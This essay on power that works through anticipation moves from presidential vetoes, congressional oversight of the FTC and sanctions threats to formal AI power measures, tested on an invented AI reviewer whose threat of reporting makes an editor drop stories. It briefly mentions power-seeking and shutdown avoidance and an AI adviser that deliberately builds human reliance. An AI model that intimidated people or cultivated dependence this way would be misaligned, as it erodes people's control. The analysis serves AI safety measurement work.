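Some threats never change. Every American president has been able to veto bills, so nobody can compare the laws that Congress passes under presidents with and without a veto. In *The Presidential Veto*, a review of the research, Cameron calls this the problem of "no institutional variation". Comparisons between American states can help, but he thinks most comparisons with other countries are too distant to be useful. He proposes using a well-developed theory to make up for the missing variation.

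The researcher writes down what each party wants and can do, works out what each would choose, and repeats the calculation with A's capacity removed. The difference between the two outcomes is the estimate of A's influence. This is the same as setting K to 0 for the newspaper owner, except that A's reaction is now also a choice the researcher has to derive.

### A veto that nobody casts

In this invented example, each policy is a point on a line, such as the level of a tax. The present policy is 0, the president's ideal is 4 and the legislature's is 10, and each prefers policies closer to its own ideal. The legislature passes one bill, which the president either signs or vetoes. If he vetoes it, policy stays at 0, because the legislature cannot override him.

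Game theorists solve such a problem by reasoning backwards from the last move, a method called backward induction. The president moves last. The present policy is 4 units from his ideal, so he will sign any bill that is no further away, which means any bill from 0 to 8. (At exactly 8 he is indifferent, and the example assumes that he signs.) The legislature can work this out before it writes the bill. Of the bills he would sign, 8 is the closest to its ideal, so it passes 8 and he signs.

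Without the veto, the legislature would pass 10. The president's silent influence is therefore 2, and the number of vetoes is 0.

The new law is 4 units from his ideal, as far away as the old policy was, so he is no better off than if the legislature had done nothing. The veto has only saved him from a law at 10, which would have been 6 units away. A journalist who compared the new law with the old one would correctly report that the legislature had got most of what it wanted.

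A president with a different ideal would have more or less influence, but would still never veto anything. A president whose ideal is 1 will sign nothing above 2, so the legislature passes 2 and his influence is 8. A president whose ideal is 5 or more will sign 10, so the legislature passes 10 and his influence is 0.

### Why presidents veto bills at all

Real presidents veto bills, but this cannot happen in the example as long as the legislature knows the president's ideal. Suppose instead that it knows only that his ideal is either 4 or 2. A president whose ideal is 2 will sign nothing above 4. The legislature can pass a bill at 4, which either president would sign, and move policy 4 units towards its ideal. Or it can gamble on a bill at 8, which moves policy 8 units if the president's ideal is 4 but is vetoed if his ideal is 2. The gamble moves policy further on average when the chance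 that his ideal is 4 is more than one half.

| Chance that the president's ideal is 4 | Bill | Chance of a veto | President's average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, for instance, three out of four presidents sign a bill that is 2 units short of what the legislature would otherwise pass, and the fourth keeps policy 10 units short, for an average shortfall of 4 units. As with the newspaper owner's punishments, the number of vetoes is a poor guide to influence, because it is zero both where influence is lowest and where it is highest.

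But vetoes can help test models of bargaining between Congress and the president. If vetoes happen only when the two sides disagree and Congress is unsure what the president will accept, they should follow certain patterns. Cameron (2000), in *Veto Bargaining*, tested a set of models by checking for such patterns. Presidents cast 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, rejecting only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed, though the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress.

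When Congress passes a new version of a vetoed bill, the theory implies that it should have learned from the veto and moved the bill towards the president's position. Cameron tested this with roll-call votes. If each legislator votes for whichever is closer to their own position, the bill or the present policy, the dividing point between yes and no votes lies halfway between the two. In the invented example, a bill at 8 divides the legislature at 4 and a bill at 4 divides it at 2. The present policy stays the same between versions, so a shift in the dividing point shows that the bill has moved, even if nobody can measure its content directly. Cameron found that such concessions were common and apparently substantial. President Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in the Congress of 1947–48, and by the time its leaders had a version that could win the two-thirds needed to override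 him, they had given up 15% of the cut for the wealthiest Americans.

Cameron's chapter *Testing the Models* (2000) also derived predictions about patterns he had not studied when he built the models, such as how the chance of a veto changes just before a presidential election. These predictions are a harder test of the models than explaining patterns he already knew.

A study by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, which Cameron reviews, comes closer to Friedrich's subject. A president gains more from a reputation for being hard to please early in his term, because it will win him concessions for years, so he is more willing to veto bills then. Congress foresees this and avoids sending him bills he would reject. McCarty's theory therefore predicts fewer vetoes when presidents are most willing to use them, and he found support for this in the timing of actual vetoes.

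In these models, the main cause of vetoes is the distance between what the president and Congress want, but Cameron reports that measures of this distance explain the number of vetoes very poorly. The opposition's share of House seats explains it much better. Once the opposition has a majority, each additional percentage point of seats is associated with about one more veto per Congress, though Cameron says the reason is unclear.

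These tests also do not measure the size of silent influence. They support the idea that Congress adjusts to what it expects the president to do, but Cameron regards the overall effect of the veto power on legislation as an open question. Attributing the difference between laws passed under friendly and hostile presidents to the veto would probably overstate its effect, because a friendly president also sends Congress his own proposals, which may pull its laws further from the centre.

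### What a president's silence means

Presidents often threaten a veto before Congress has finished a bill. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann 2000) uses 443 bills from 1945 to 1992 to compare two models of these threats. In the commitment model, a president is penalized for breaking his word, so a threat limits his freedom to sign the bill. In the coordination model, he faces no penalty for making or breaking a threat, but Congress can still learn something from it about what he will accept. He may be bluffing, and the bluff can work because other presidents who make the same threat mean it.

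Congress made no concessions on 33 of the 106 bills that drew a veto threat, made some on 63, and gave the president everything he asked for on 10. The commitment model implies that a president never signs a bill that falls short of his demands. But after correcting for the large share of vetoed bills in their sample, the researchers estimated that 53% of threatened bills fell short and were signed anyway. The coordination model allows this, so it fits better, although neither model can explain why Congress conceded nothing on 33 bills.

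The coordination model always allows an outcome in which Congress ignores threats, and often a second in which threats work, but it does not predict which will occur. To make the model refutable, Cameron and colleagues assumed that threats work whenever the model allows it, and that presidents make no threats when it does not. They defended both assumptions as reasonable and acknowledged that the test depended on them.

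The choice of model matters even more for the bills that drew no threat. The president signed 244 bills in the sample without having threatened a veto. In the invented example, where the legislature knows the president's ideal, he says nothing and still moves the law from 10 to 8. In the coordination model, when threats work, a president who says nothing signals that he will accept Congress's favourite bill, and Congress passes it. The public record is the same in both cases, but the silent president's influence is 2 in the first model and zero in the second.

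### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Researchers have similarly disagreed about whether Congress controls the agencies that carry out its laws. Congressional committees seldom hold hearings on an agency's work and often know little about it, and many observers concluded that agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) argued that the same facts could also mean that committees control agencies effectively. Committees can cut an agency's budget, influence appointments to it and subject it to hostile hearings. If agencies act to avoid these sanctions, then the more effective the "club behind the door" is, the less often a committee has to use it. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of student notes, the fuller 1983 version of the study traces this argument to the law of anticipated reactions.

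Weingast and Moran could not settle the question from silence, so they looked for something that varied. The committees' capacity to punish stayed much the same, but their members changed, and so did what those members wanted. Their measure was therefore wish-based, in the terms used earlier. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law. They measured the wishes of the senators on its supervising subcommittee using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters.

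Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings rose, the FTC tended to bring a larger share of its cases under a new consumer lending law and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the Senate average fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress held angry hearings on the FTC and began to restrict its powers. The press described a runaway agency that Congress had finally caught, but Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been following the old subcommittee closely and could not drop its pending cases fast enough to suit the new one. On their account, the sanctions were visible because B had misjudged A, which is also how Friedrich explained visible reversals.

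Two critics responded in *Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, on the letters page of Regulation, which had published the article. Paul Chassy, a legal scholar, doubted the measure of wishes because the subcommittee's new chairman had a low liberal rating but a good record on consumer protection. Chassy also argued that the FTC brought fewer cases under the small-business law because a chairman who favoured them had left, and fewer consumer cases because it had started to write general rules instead.

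Robert Katzmann argued that Congress was quiet for most of the 1970s because it thought the FTC was performing well. He added that the subcommittee's membership had changed at the same time as business lobbying and public opinion. Weingast and Moran answered that the professional habits of lawyers and economists, which Katzmann had stressed in his book on the agency, could not explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year with the subcommittee's membership.

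That is good evidence against the claim that the agency ignored Congress, but it does not show that the agency was afraid. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee in the Senate and had written much of the law he went on to enforce. An official like that may do what the committee wants because he wants it too. If senators arranged his appointment for that reason, they influenced the agency by choosing B rather than through B's expectations. Public opinion could also have moved senators and commissioners in the same direction without either group paying attention to the other.

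The political scientist Terry Moe took up the question in a 1987 study of another agency, the National Labor Relations Board. As Wikisum's *Moe* summarises it, he warned against naming any one body, such as Congress, as the controller, because several influence what an agency does. This considerably weakens any inference from a committee's inactivity to its influence, since the committee would have just as little to do if the agency were anticipating the president or the courts, or nobody at all. Weingast (1984), in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, took a more modest position than the earlier article might suggest. He thought the evidence ruled out dominance by agencies, but he did not try to decide whether Congress dominated or shared its influence with others. He treated congressional control as a useful assumption, as economists do when they assume that firms maximise profits.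 Such an assumption can generate good predictions, but a researcher who starts from it cannot then cite it as a finding about who has power.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Reasoning backwards can also show which cases are missing from a dataset. Most scholars of economic sanctions long thought that sanctions rarely work. A standard collection of 116 cases put the success rate at 34%, but only five of those cases had ended at the threat stage. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that scholars should look for successes there, before sanctions are imposed. Sanctions hurt both sides, and a country that believes the threat and would rather give in than suffer them does best to give in before they start. If both sides knew everything about each other and could compromise on any demand, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions.

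To test this, Drezner needed threats that left a record even when they succeeded. He found them in American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where official procedures make most threats public. He counted a threat as successful only if the other country made significant concessions and carried them out.

| Subject of dispute | Cases ending with a threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
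|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

A researcher who studied only the sanctions that the United States imposed would have missed 90 of the 115 successes. The difference for trade alone could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is strong. The countries in the other 60 cases were probably the most determined to resist, so the pattern does not mean that the United States would have done better in those cases by stopping at a threat.

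These threats were explicit, so Drezner's data still leave out advance compliance. He acknowledged in a footnote that some governments probably comply before the United States threatens them. Mangini (2024), in *How effective is trade conditionality*, makes a similar point about trade privileges for developing countries. States often receive a threat only after they have done something wrong, so a list of threats omits any government that behaved well because it expected a threat. Drezner also noted that a government may keep quiet about a demand it expects the other side to refuse. Adding the silent cases to the data would therefore bring in unseen failures as well as unseen successes.

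### What the estimates owe to assumed preferences

Suppose a researcher studying the invented legislature knows only that it passed a bill at 8 and that the president signed it. If the legislature's ideal was 8, the president had no influence, because it would have passed the same bill without him. If its ideal was 10, his influence was 2, and if its ideal was 14, his influence was 6. Nothing in the law or its passage distinguishes these cases, so the estimate is only as good as the evidence about what the legislature would have done without him.

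Such evidence is hard to get from the legislature's own conduct. A roll-call vote shows which of two policies a member preferred, but the leaders who wrote the bill may already have adjusted it to suit the president. Party manifestos avoid that problem but may contain more than anyone means to pass. Bills that the legislature sent to an earlier, friendlier president are probably a better guide, as long as its members have not changed much since.

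The researcher often cannot place the law on the line either because, as Cameron points out, there is no generally accepted way to measure a bill's ideological content. The researcher then has to calculate the law from the president's ideal, and small errors in that ideal produce larger errors in the estimated influence. If the legislature's ideal is 10, a president whose ideal is 3.5 has an influence of 3, and one at 4.5 has an influence of 1.

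The president's influence depends on the rules as well as on preferences. Suppose a two-thirds majority can override a veto, and the member whose vote would complete that majority has an ideal of 4.5. That member prefers any bill below 9 to the present policy and, if indifferent members vote yes, will also support 9. The legislature now passes 9 whatever the president does, and his influence falls from 2 to 1. If he vetoes the bill anyway to make a point, the number of vetoes rises by one even though his influence has halved.

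Cameron suggests that theory may at least put bounds on the size of an effect. If the law is at 8 and there is good evidence that the legislature's ideal is between 9 and 12, the president's influence is between 1 and 4. That range is wide, but it excludes zero, the figure a count of his vetoes would give.

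## Testing formal AI measures of power on advance compliance

AI researchers have developed measures of power to tell whether an AI system is accumulating power and how much power people keep as they hand more decisions to such systems. In the veto models, Congress chooses a bill by working out what the president would do. Most of the AI measures have no such step, because they treat other people as part of the system's environment.

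The invented newspaper provides a test of whether these measures detect advance compliance. Suppose an AI reviewer replaces the owner and aims to keep critical stories out of the paper. It can object to a story before publication or stay silent, and it may report the editor to the management for running a critical story. A report harms her as much as the owner's punishment did. The other numbers are unchanged, so if the reviewer has not objected, the chance of a report is 0.75 with a feared reviewer and 0.25 with a milder one.

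The editor therefore behaves as before, dropping 95 stories in 100 when the feared reviewer is silent and 45 when the milder one is. Fear accounts for 75 of the 95 and 25 of the 45, so a good measure of influence over the newspaper should rank the feared reviewer higher. None of the papers discussed below contains this example, and the newspaper figures are new calculations from those papers' definitions.

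### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Engineers use the same quantity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from the reviewer's action to what happens to the story.

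The calculation starts from mutual information, which is the average amount an observer learns about the outcome from being told the action. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can produce. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A reviewer whose objection always stopped a story and whose silence always let it through would have an empowerment of 1 bit.

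At the newspaper, an objection always leads to a dropped story, and silence leads to one with probability d. For a channel of this shape, the capacity is:

empowerment = log2(1 + (1 − d) × d^(d/(1 − d)))

The feared reviewer (d = 0.95) scores about 0.027 bits, and the milder one (d = 0.45) scores about 0.363 bits, over thirteen times as much. If nobody feared the reviewer and the editor dropped only the 20 weak stories, the score would be 0.618 bits. If fear made her drop everything, it would be zero.

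Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so the reviewer does not have to act to score well. The feared reviewer would have to object to about 63% of stories to realize its 0.027 bits, but it gets the same score if it never objects. This makes empowerment suit Friedrich's subject. But it measures only what the reviewer could change by acting, given an editor who is already afraid. Dahl's M ranked the two owners in the wrong order because it used the same baseline.

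To allow for mistaken beliefs, *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the feared reviewer wrongly believed that, without an objection, the editor would drop only weak stories, its subjective empowerment would be 0.618 bits, but its objective empowerment would still be 0.027 bits. The distinction covers only the beliefs of the agent whose empowerment is being measured, here the reviewer, so it leaves out the editor's beliefs about the reviewer.

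Calculating the editor's empowerment instead does not distinguish the two reviewers. She has 1 bit under both, because she can run or drop any story and the result is visible either way. She has the same physical control over the paper as an editor with nothing to fear.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured power by how well an agent could achieve a range of goals. (This is not the Turner who studied Friedrich's career.) They represented each goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. They showed that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

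They called their measure POWER. For an agent in state s, it is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state, V* is the highest total reward the agent could expect from that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula averages over the possible reward functions. If the outcome of a single step is permanent, as when a story is either printed or dropped for good, the formula reduces to the average of the best results the agent could expect from that step.

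Suppose the reviewer has two equally likely goals, getting a story dropped and getting it published, each worth 1 if achieved and 0 if not. To get the story dropped, the reviewer's best action is to object, which always works. To get it published, the best action is to stay silent, which works with probability 0.05 for the feared reviewer and 0.55 for the milder one. POWER is therefore (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525 for the feared reviewer and (1 + 0.55)/2 = 0.775 for the milder one.

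Weighting the two goals differently cannot reverse this ranking. Both reviewers can always get a story dropped, but the milder one is better at getting a story published, so it scores higher unless publication has no weight.

POWER varies the agent's goal, but the environment responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever that goal is, so POWER is not a wish-based measure. Turner and colleagues illustrate their theory with Pac-Man, keeping the rules fixed while the player's reward function changes. A ghost may react to where the player goes, but not to what the player wants. Likewise, in the calculation above, the editor keeps dropping 95 stories when the reviewer's goal changes to publication, because she fears a reviewer that wants them dropped.

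If the editor knows the feared reviewer's goal, she drops only the 20 weak stories when the reviewer wants stories published and does not punish her for leaving any out. The reviewer then achieves its two goals with probabilities 1 and 0.80, and its score rises from 0.525 to 0.90.

The milder reviewer also scores 0.90, because it can stop any story by objecting. To compare what the two reviewers achieve through anticipation, a researcher has to rule out objections. Without objecting, the feared reviewer gets a story dropped with probability 0.95 when that is its goal and published with probability 0.80 when that is its goal, for an average of 0.875. The milder reviewer averages 0.625. A reviewer the editor ignored would score 0.50, because she would drop 20 stories and run 80 whatever its goal.

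A defender of the original definition could add an action, such as a public statement that the reviewer no longer minds criticism. If the editor believed it, she would again drop only 20 stories, and the feared reviewer would score 0.90 with no change to the theory. This repair is reasonable when such a statement exists and would be credible. But it makes the score depend on whether the researcher thought to include that action, and a frightened editor has good reason to doubt the statement.

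Turner and colleagues did not present POWER as a measure of influence over people. They noted that researchers did not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER tends to disempower others.

### A goal that takes effect without an action

A more recent paper, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), makes the missing route easier to see. It studies how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. This quantity, called goal revelation, is defined as the mutual information between the goal and the course of events. The paper focuses on a human's goals, but the definition works equally well for the AI reviewer's.

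They proved that goal revelation can never exceed the information the agent's actions carry into the world, which can never exceed the agent's empowerment. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour is "the only channel through which the goal reaches the world". This assumption holds in their model because the other party, a robot, does not know the human's goal.

The newspaper editor knows the reviewer's goal. Suppose the feared reviewer is equally likely to want stories dropped or published, and never objects to anything. The editor drops 95 stories in 100 if the reviewer wants them dropped, and 20 in 100 if the reviewer wants them published. An observer who sees what happens to one story gains about 0.480 bits of information about the reviewer's goal. For the milder reviewer, the figure is about 0.052 bits.

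The reviewer does the same thing in both cases, so its actions carry no information. Goal revelation is still 0.480 bits, about eighteen times the feared reviewer's empowerment calculated earlier. The theorem is sound, but its assumption fails under advance compliance. If an AI system's goals showed up in people's conduct more strongly than its actions could explain, that would be some evidence that people were anticipating it, provided that nothing else, such as a common instruction from management, was shaping both the goals and the conduct.

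Goal revelation ranks the two reviewers correctly, but it cannot distinguish compliance from defiance. An editor who dropped 20 stories when the reviewer wanted them dropped and 95 when the reviewer wanted them published would produce the same 0.480 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a similar example, in which revelation is 0.9 bits both for a system that fulfils a person's goal 90% of the time and for one that never does. A researcher must also check whether the agent gets what it wants.

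### An adviser that can only talk

Some AI systems only give advice and cannot punish anyone or act on the world directly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines whether being able to ignore such a system at any time keeps people safe from it. The model uses a single number, ε, for the probability that a person does what the message directs; otherwise, they do what they would have done anyway.

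The advice can also change ε:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance does not fade, two such messages raise ε from 0 to 0.10 and then to 0.19. An adviser that builds reliance gets slightly less approval now and more later, so its total approval rises only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the adviser that maximises approval never builds reliance in sessions of 15 exchanges, but does in sessions of 16.

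Oberman measures the adviser's power as the largest shift from the person's default behaviour that the adviser could cause with the messages available to it. This deviation measure is zero by design when messages have no effect. For a single decision, it equals ε if some message can direct a choice that the person would not otherwise make.

A separate measure of the human's power is the value that people can guarantee themselves against the worst possible messages. It uses the worst case, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. Suppose each good decision is worth 1 to the editor, and she follows her adviser 40% of the time. In the worst case, the advice is bad every time she follows it, so she can guarantee herself only 0.6 per decision.

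This figure stays the same even if the adviser is harmless. Oberman describes an adviser, which he calls an echo, that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The editor's paper would be the same as without advice, but she would have lost the same control, because she could not resist if the adviser changed. The deviation measure would also stay at 0.4, since it depends on the messages the adviser could send.

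| What the editor does | Deviation measure | Value she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Follows harmful advice 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Follows an echo 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Drops stories she expects the adviser to oppose, and ignores its messages | 0 | 1 |
| Infers from one message which other stories it would oppose, and drops those too | Outside the model | Outside the model |

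In the first two rows, both measures detect an adviser's unused power over somebody who has stopped questioning its advice. Neither detects the advance compliance of the editor in the third row, who may drop 75 good stories without asking about any of them. The adviser's messages to her make no difference, so the deviation is zero. The guarantee is still 1 because it depends on the best she could do, and she could run all 75.

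Oberman explicitly leaves out the behaviour in the last row. His example is a driver who is told to turn, infers that there must be traffic ahead, and takes her own route. A technical supplement shows that people who can draw such inferences from the content of messages can guarantee themselves at least as much as people who cannot, since they are free to disregard it. But this result does not predict what they will do. For example, an editor who learns an adviser's tastes from a few early messages may use that knowledge to avoid every later disagreement.

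A researcher could find the missing 75 stories by comparing the editor's choices before the newspaper installed the adviser with the choices she now makes without consulting it. In principle, the researcher could observe Oberman's baseline, the person acting without the adviser, at the start. But the deviation measure holds the person's default fixed and compares outcomes with and without the influence of messages. If the researcher estimates that default from the editor's present behaviour, the baseline will include her anticipation.

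Oberman maintains that the model recovers the first two classical faces of power, but leaves the third, Lukes's idea that power can shape what people want, for later work. The model matches the first face well. Its default behaviour corresponds to Dahl's "otherwise", and its deviation measure gives the size of the change. But the model also has the same weakness as Dahl's formula, because a person who has already adjusted shows no further change when a message arrives.

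The claim about the second face is weaker. Oberman equates agenda control with a decline in what people can guarantee themselves. That fits cases where someone removes an option, but Bachrach and Baratz were also concerned with people who keep a grievance to themselves. The silence of the school administrators in Springdale is a standard example of a nondecision. But they could still have spoken up, so in the model their guarantee would be intact as long as they were not following anyone's messages.

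### How much power the editor has left

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, came closer to including the human's expectations. They proposed an AI system whose objective is to preserve and increase human power, which they measured by the effective number of goals a person can reach. In a simple case, the formula is:

human power = log2(sum of V² over the person's possible goals)

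V is the probability that the person reaches a goal when pursuing it. A person who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log2(2) = 1 bit of power.

The calculation predicts what the person will do by assuming they expect the worst action the AI system has not publicly ruled out, but it uses the system's actual behaviour to find how often they succeed.

Suppose the editor's possible goals are to publish a story without being reported, and to bring about any other outcome. She can always achieve the second by dropping the story. When she pursues the first, in the model she expects that she is certain to be reported if she runs the story, so running it seems as useless as dropping it, and she chooses at random. She runs it half the time, and when she does, she escapes a report with probability 0.25 under the feared reviewer or 0.75 under the milder one. V is therefore 0.125 or 0.375.

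| Reviewer | V for publishing without a report | Editor's power |
|---|---|---|
| Feared | 0.125 | 0.02 bits |
| Milder | 0.375 | 0.19 bits |
| Never reports, but has made no commitment | 0.5 | 0.32 bits |
| Has committed itself never to report | 1 | 1 bit |

The ranking is correct, since the editor has less power under the feared reviewer. In the last two rows, neither reviewer would ever report her, but only the public commitment gives her a reason to run stories, and the reviewer who makes it scores better on the measure.

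The editor's real fear, however, does not affect this result. In the model, she is certain that every reviewer that has made no commitment will punish her, and the difference between the first two rows comes from how often the reviewers actually report her. The measure would not change if a colleague's story frightened one editor more than another. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this pessimistic assumption to encourage AI systems to make commitments, not to be realistic.

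The result also depends on the choice of goals. If her two possible goals were to see the story published and to see it dropped, she could achieve either with certainty and would have 1 bit of power under every reviewer. The threat affects her measured power only if the researcher includes avoiding a report in her goals.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a more recent paper on measuring human power, gives the AI system a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. A researcher could base that model on the editor's record. The editor runs 5 of the 80 good stories under the feared reviewer and 55 under the milder one, so V for publishing a good story would be 0.0625 under the first and 0.6875 under the second. The same formula as before would put her power at about 0.006 bits and 0.56 bits, respectively. These figures reflect her fear, but only because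 the researcher first measured its effects and supplied them as an input.

Both versions measure what the editor has lost without identifying who has gained influence over the paper. Her score would be just as low if the reviewer sent reports at random and did not care which stories appeared.

### Performative power

Firms that run digital platforms often influence people by changing a rule. For example, if a video site starts to recommend longer videos, creators may lengthen theirs to rank higher. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring a firm's power by the largest average change from people's current behaviour that the firm could cause by taking a different action, typically using a different prediction or ranking algorithm.

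In the main theoretical model of performative power, people know the algorithm and change their features to get a better result, as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. They anticipate how the algorithm will react and adjust to it. This makes performative power a more promising measure of advance compliance than empowerment or POWER, but what it measures depends heavily on which alternative actions the researcher considers.

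For the newspaper, the behaviour is whether the editor drops a story. The table gives the reviewer's performative power for three choices of alternative, including a reviewer that the editor does not fear because it currently never reports her.

| Alternatives to the present situation | Feared reviewer | Milder reviewer | Unfeared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer objects to every story | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
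| The reviewer openly adopts any other chance of reporting | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| The reviewer openly stops reporting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first row reproduces Dahl's M and its wrong ranking. In the second row, the feared reviewer scores higher than the milder one, but the unfeared reviewer scores highest because it could openly become harsh and cause the editor to drop all 80 good stories. This ranking makes sense as a measure of how far a firm could move people from where they are now, but not of how far it has already moved them.

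Only the third row measures the influence that fear already has. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers can use performative power either to assess what a platform could do or to estimate the effect of what it has done. Estimating that effect requires a comparison with the rule people would face if the conduct in question stopped.

Performative power also misses some influence when several firms make the same demand. Hardt and colleagues analysed two competing firms that each accept people whose score passes a threshold. In equilibrium, both firms set the lowest threshold they can without making a loss, and each has zero performative power because people would go to the other firm if one raised its threshold. Yet some people still change their features to pass the shared threshold. The editor who fears both an owner and an advertiser is in a similar position, because a change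 by only one of them makes no difference to her.

The definition does not require a researcher to know what the firm wants. That makes it easier to use in an antitrust case, but it also means a high score is not evidence of compliance. People might respond to a new algorithm in ways the firm dislikes, and those responses would count just as much.

### Causal games

Most of these measures lack a way to specify whether people know about a change before they decide what to do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides one by combining structural causal models with game theory. In a causal game, some variables are decisions, and each agent chooses a decision rule, which specifies what it will do in each situation it might face.

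They represent each decision rule as a separate variable. An arrow pointing to it shows what the agent considers when choosing the rule, such as another agent's rule or the payoffs in the game. At the newspaper, one arrow would run from the reviewer's goal to its rule for reporting stories, and another from that rule to the editor's rule for dropping them. The second arrow represents anticipation, and it exists even if the reviewer never sends a report.

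In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker decides whether to go to university before an automated hiring system either offers them a job or rejects them. The system has data on whether the worker has a degree, but not on whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

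If half of all workers are hard-working, these payoffs allow an equilibrium in which the system would reject anyone without a degree, so every worker goes to university and the system hires them all. The payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. The records of the system's decisions contain only job offers in both cases, although in the first case the prospect of rejection sent everyone to university.

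Suppose somebody changes the system so that it hires every applicant. If workers learn of the change before choosing, none of them has a reason to go to university. Hammond and colleagues call this a pre-policy intervention, because it happens before agents choose their decision rules. They call it a post-policy intervention if the change comes after workers have chosen, in which case all of them have already gone.

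The same distinction separates the two earlier newspaper cases, one where the editor knows that the party she fears has become indifferent and one where she doesn't. The difference between the cases is the effect of her anticipation, 75 stories for the feared reviewer and 25 for the milder one. POWER, as Turner and colleagues defined it, changes the goal but keeps the editor's rule fixed. The corrected score of 0.90 comes from changing the goal first and then letting her respond.

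The basic framework assumes that every agent knows the values that define the game, so it cannot represent an editor who is wrong about the reviewer. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing this assumption adds complications. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) addresses part of the problem by letting each agent choose based only on the changes it can see. A researcher could then ask what would happen if the editor learned that the reviewer had become indifferent but her deputy did not, and so kept dropping stories for fear of the reviewer.

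A drawback of causal games is that the researcher has to specify what each party wants and how it chooses. For the reviewer, this includes explaining why it would report a story after it has appeared, when a report can no longer keep it out of the paper. Game theorists often exclude threats that would not be worth carrying out. An AI reviewer may carry them out anyway because its designers have fixed how often it sends reports, and the model has to include this.

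A game may also have several equilibria. In the hiring example, the system has a large effect on education in one equilibrium and none in the other. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking whether a statement holds in every equilibrium or only in some. The answer to a question about silent influence may therefore be a range. A causal game is a way to state a comparison, not a measure of power, so the researcher still has to choose which goal to change and what to count as the outcome.

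The final table compares the results for the two reviewers. Units differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The figures for the advice model are for an editor who ignores the messages and relies on her own guesses.

| Measure | What the researcher varies | How the editor's expectations enter | Feared reviewer | Milder reviewer | Correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
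| Empowerment | The reviewer's actions | Fixed, as part of the environment | 0.027 bits | 0.363 bits | No |
| POWER | The reviewer's goal and actions | Fixed, as part of the environment | 0.525 | 0.775 | No |
| POWER, if the editor knows the goal and the reviewer stays silent | The reviewer's goal | Follow the goal | 0.875 | 0.625 | Yes |
| Goal revelation, if the editor knows the goal | The reviewer's goal | Follow the goal | 0.480 bits | 0.052 bits | Yes |
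| Deviation in the advice model | The adviser's messages | Hidden in her default behaviour | 0 | 0 | No, a tie |
| Human power (a low score means the editor has little) | The editor's goal | Assumed to be the worst case | 0.02 bits | 0.19 bits | Yes |
| Performative power, against any chance of reporting | The reviewer's rule | Follow the rule | 0.75 | 0.55 | Yes, but an unfeared reviewer scores 0.80 |
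| Causal game, with the goal changed before or after the editor chooses | The reviewer's goal and the timing of the change | Follow the goal only if she learns of the change in time | 75 stories | 25 stories | Yes |

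## Measuring advance deference to AI systems

The AI reviewer at the newspaper is fictional, but real employers and universities now use AI to assess people, who can guess what it scores highly. If people change what they submit because of that guess, the system has influenced them before it assesses their work.

### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

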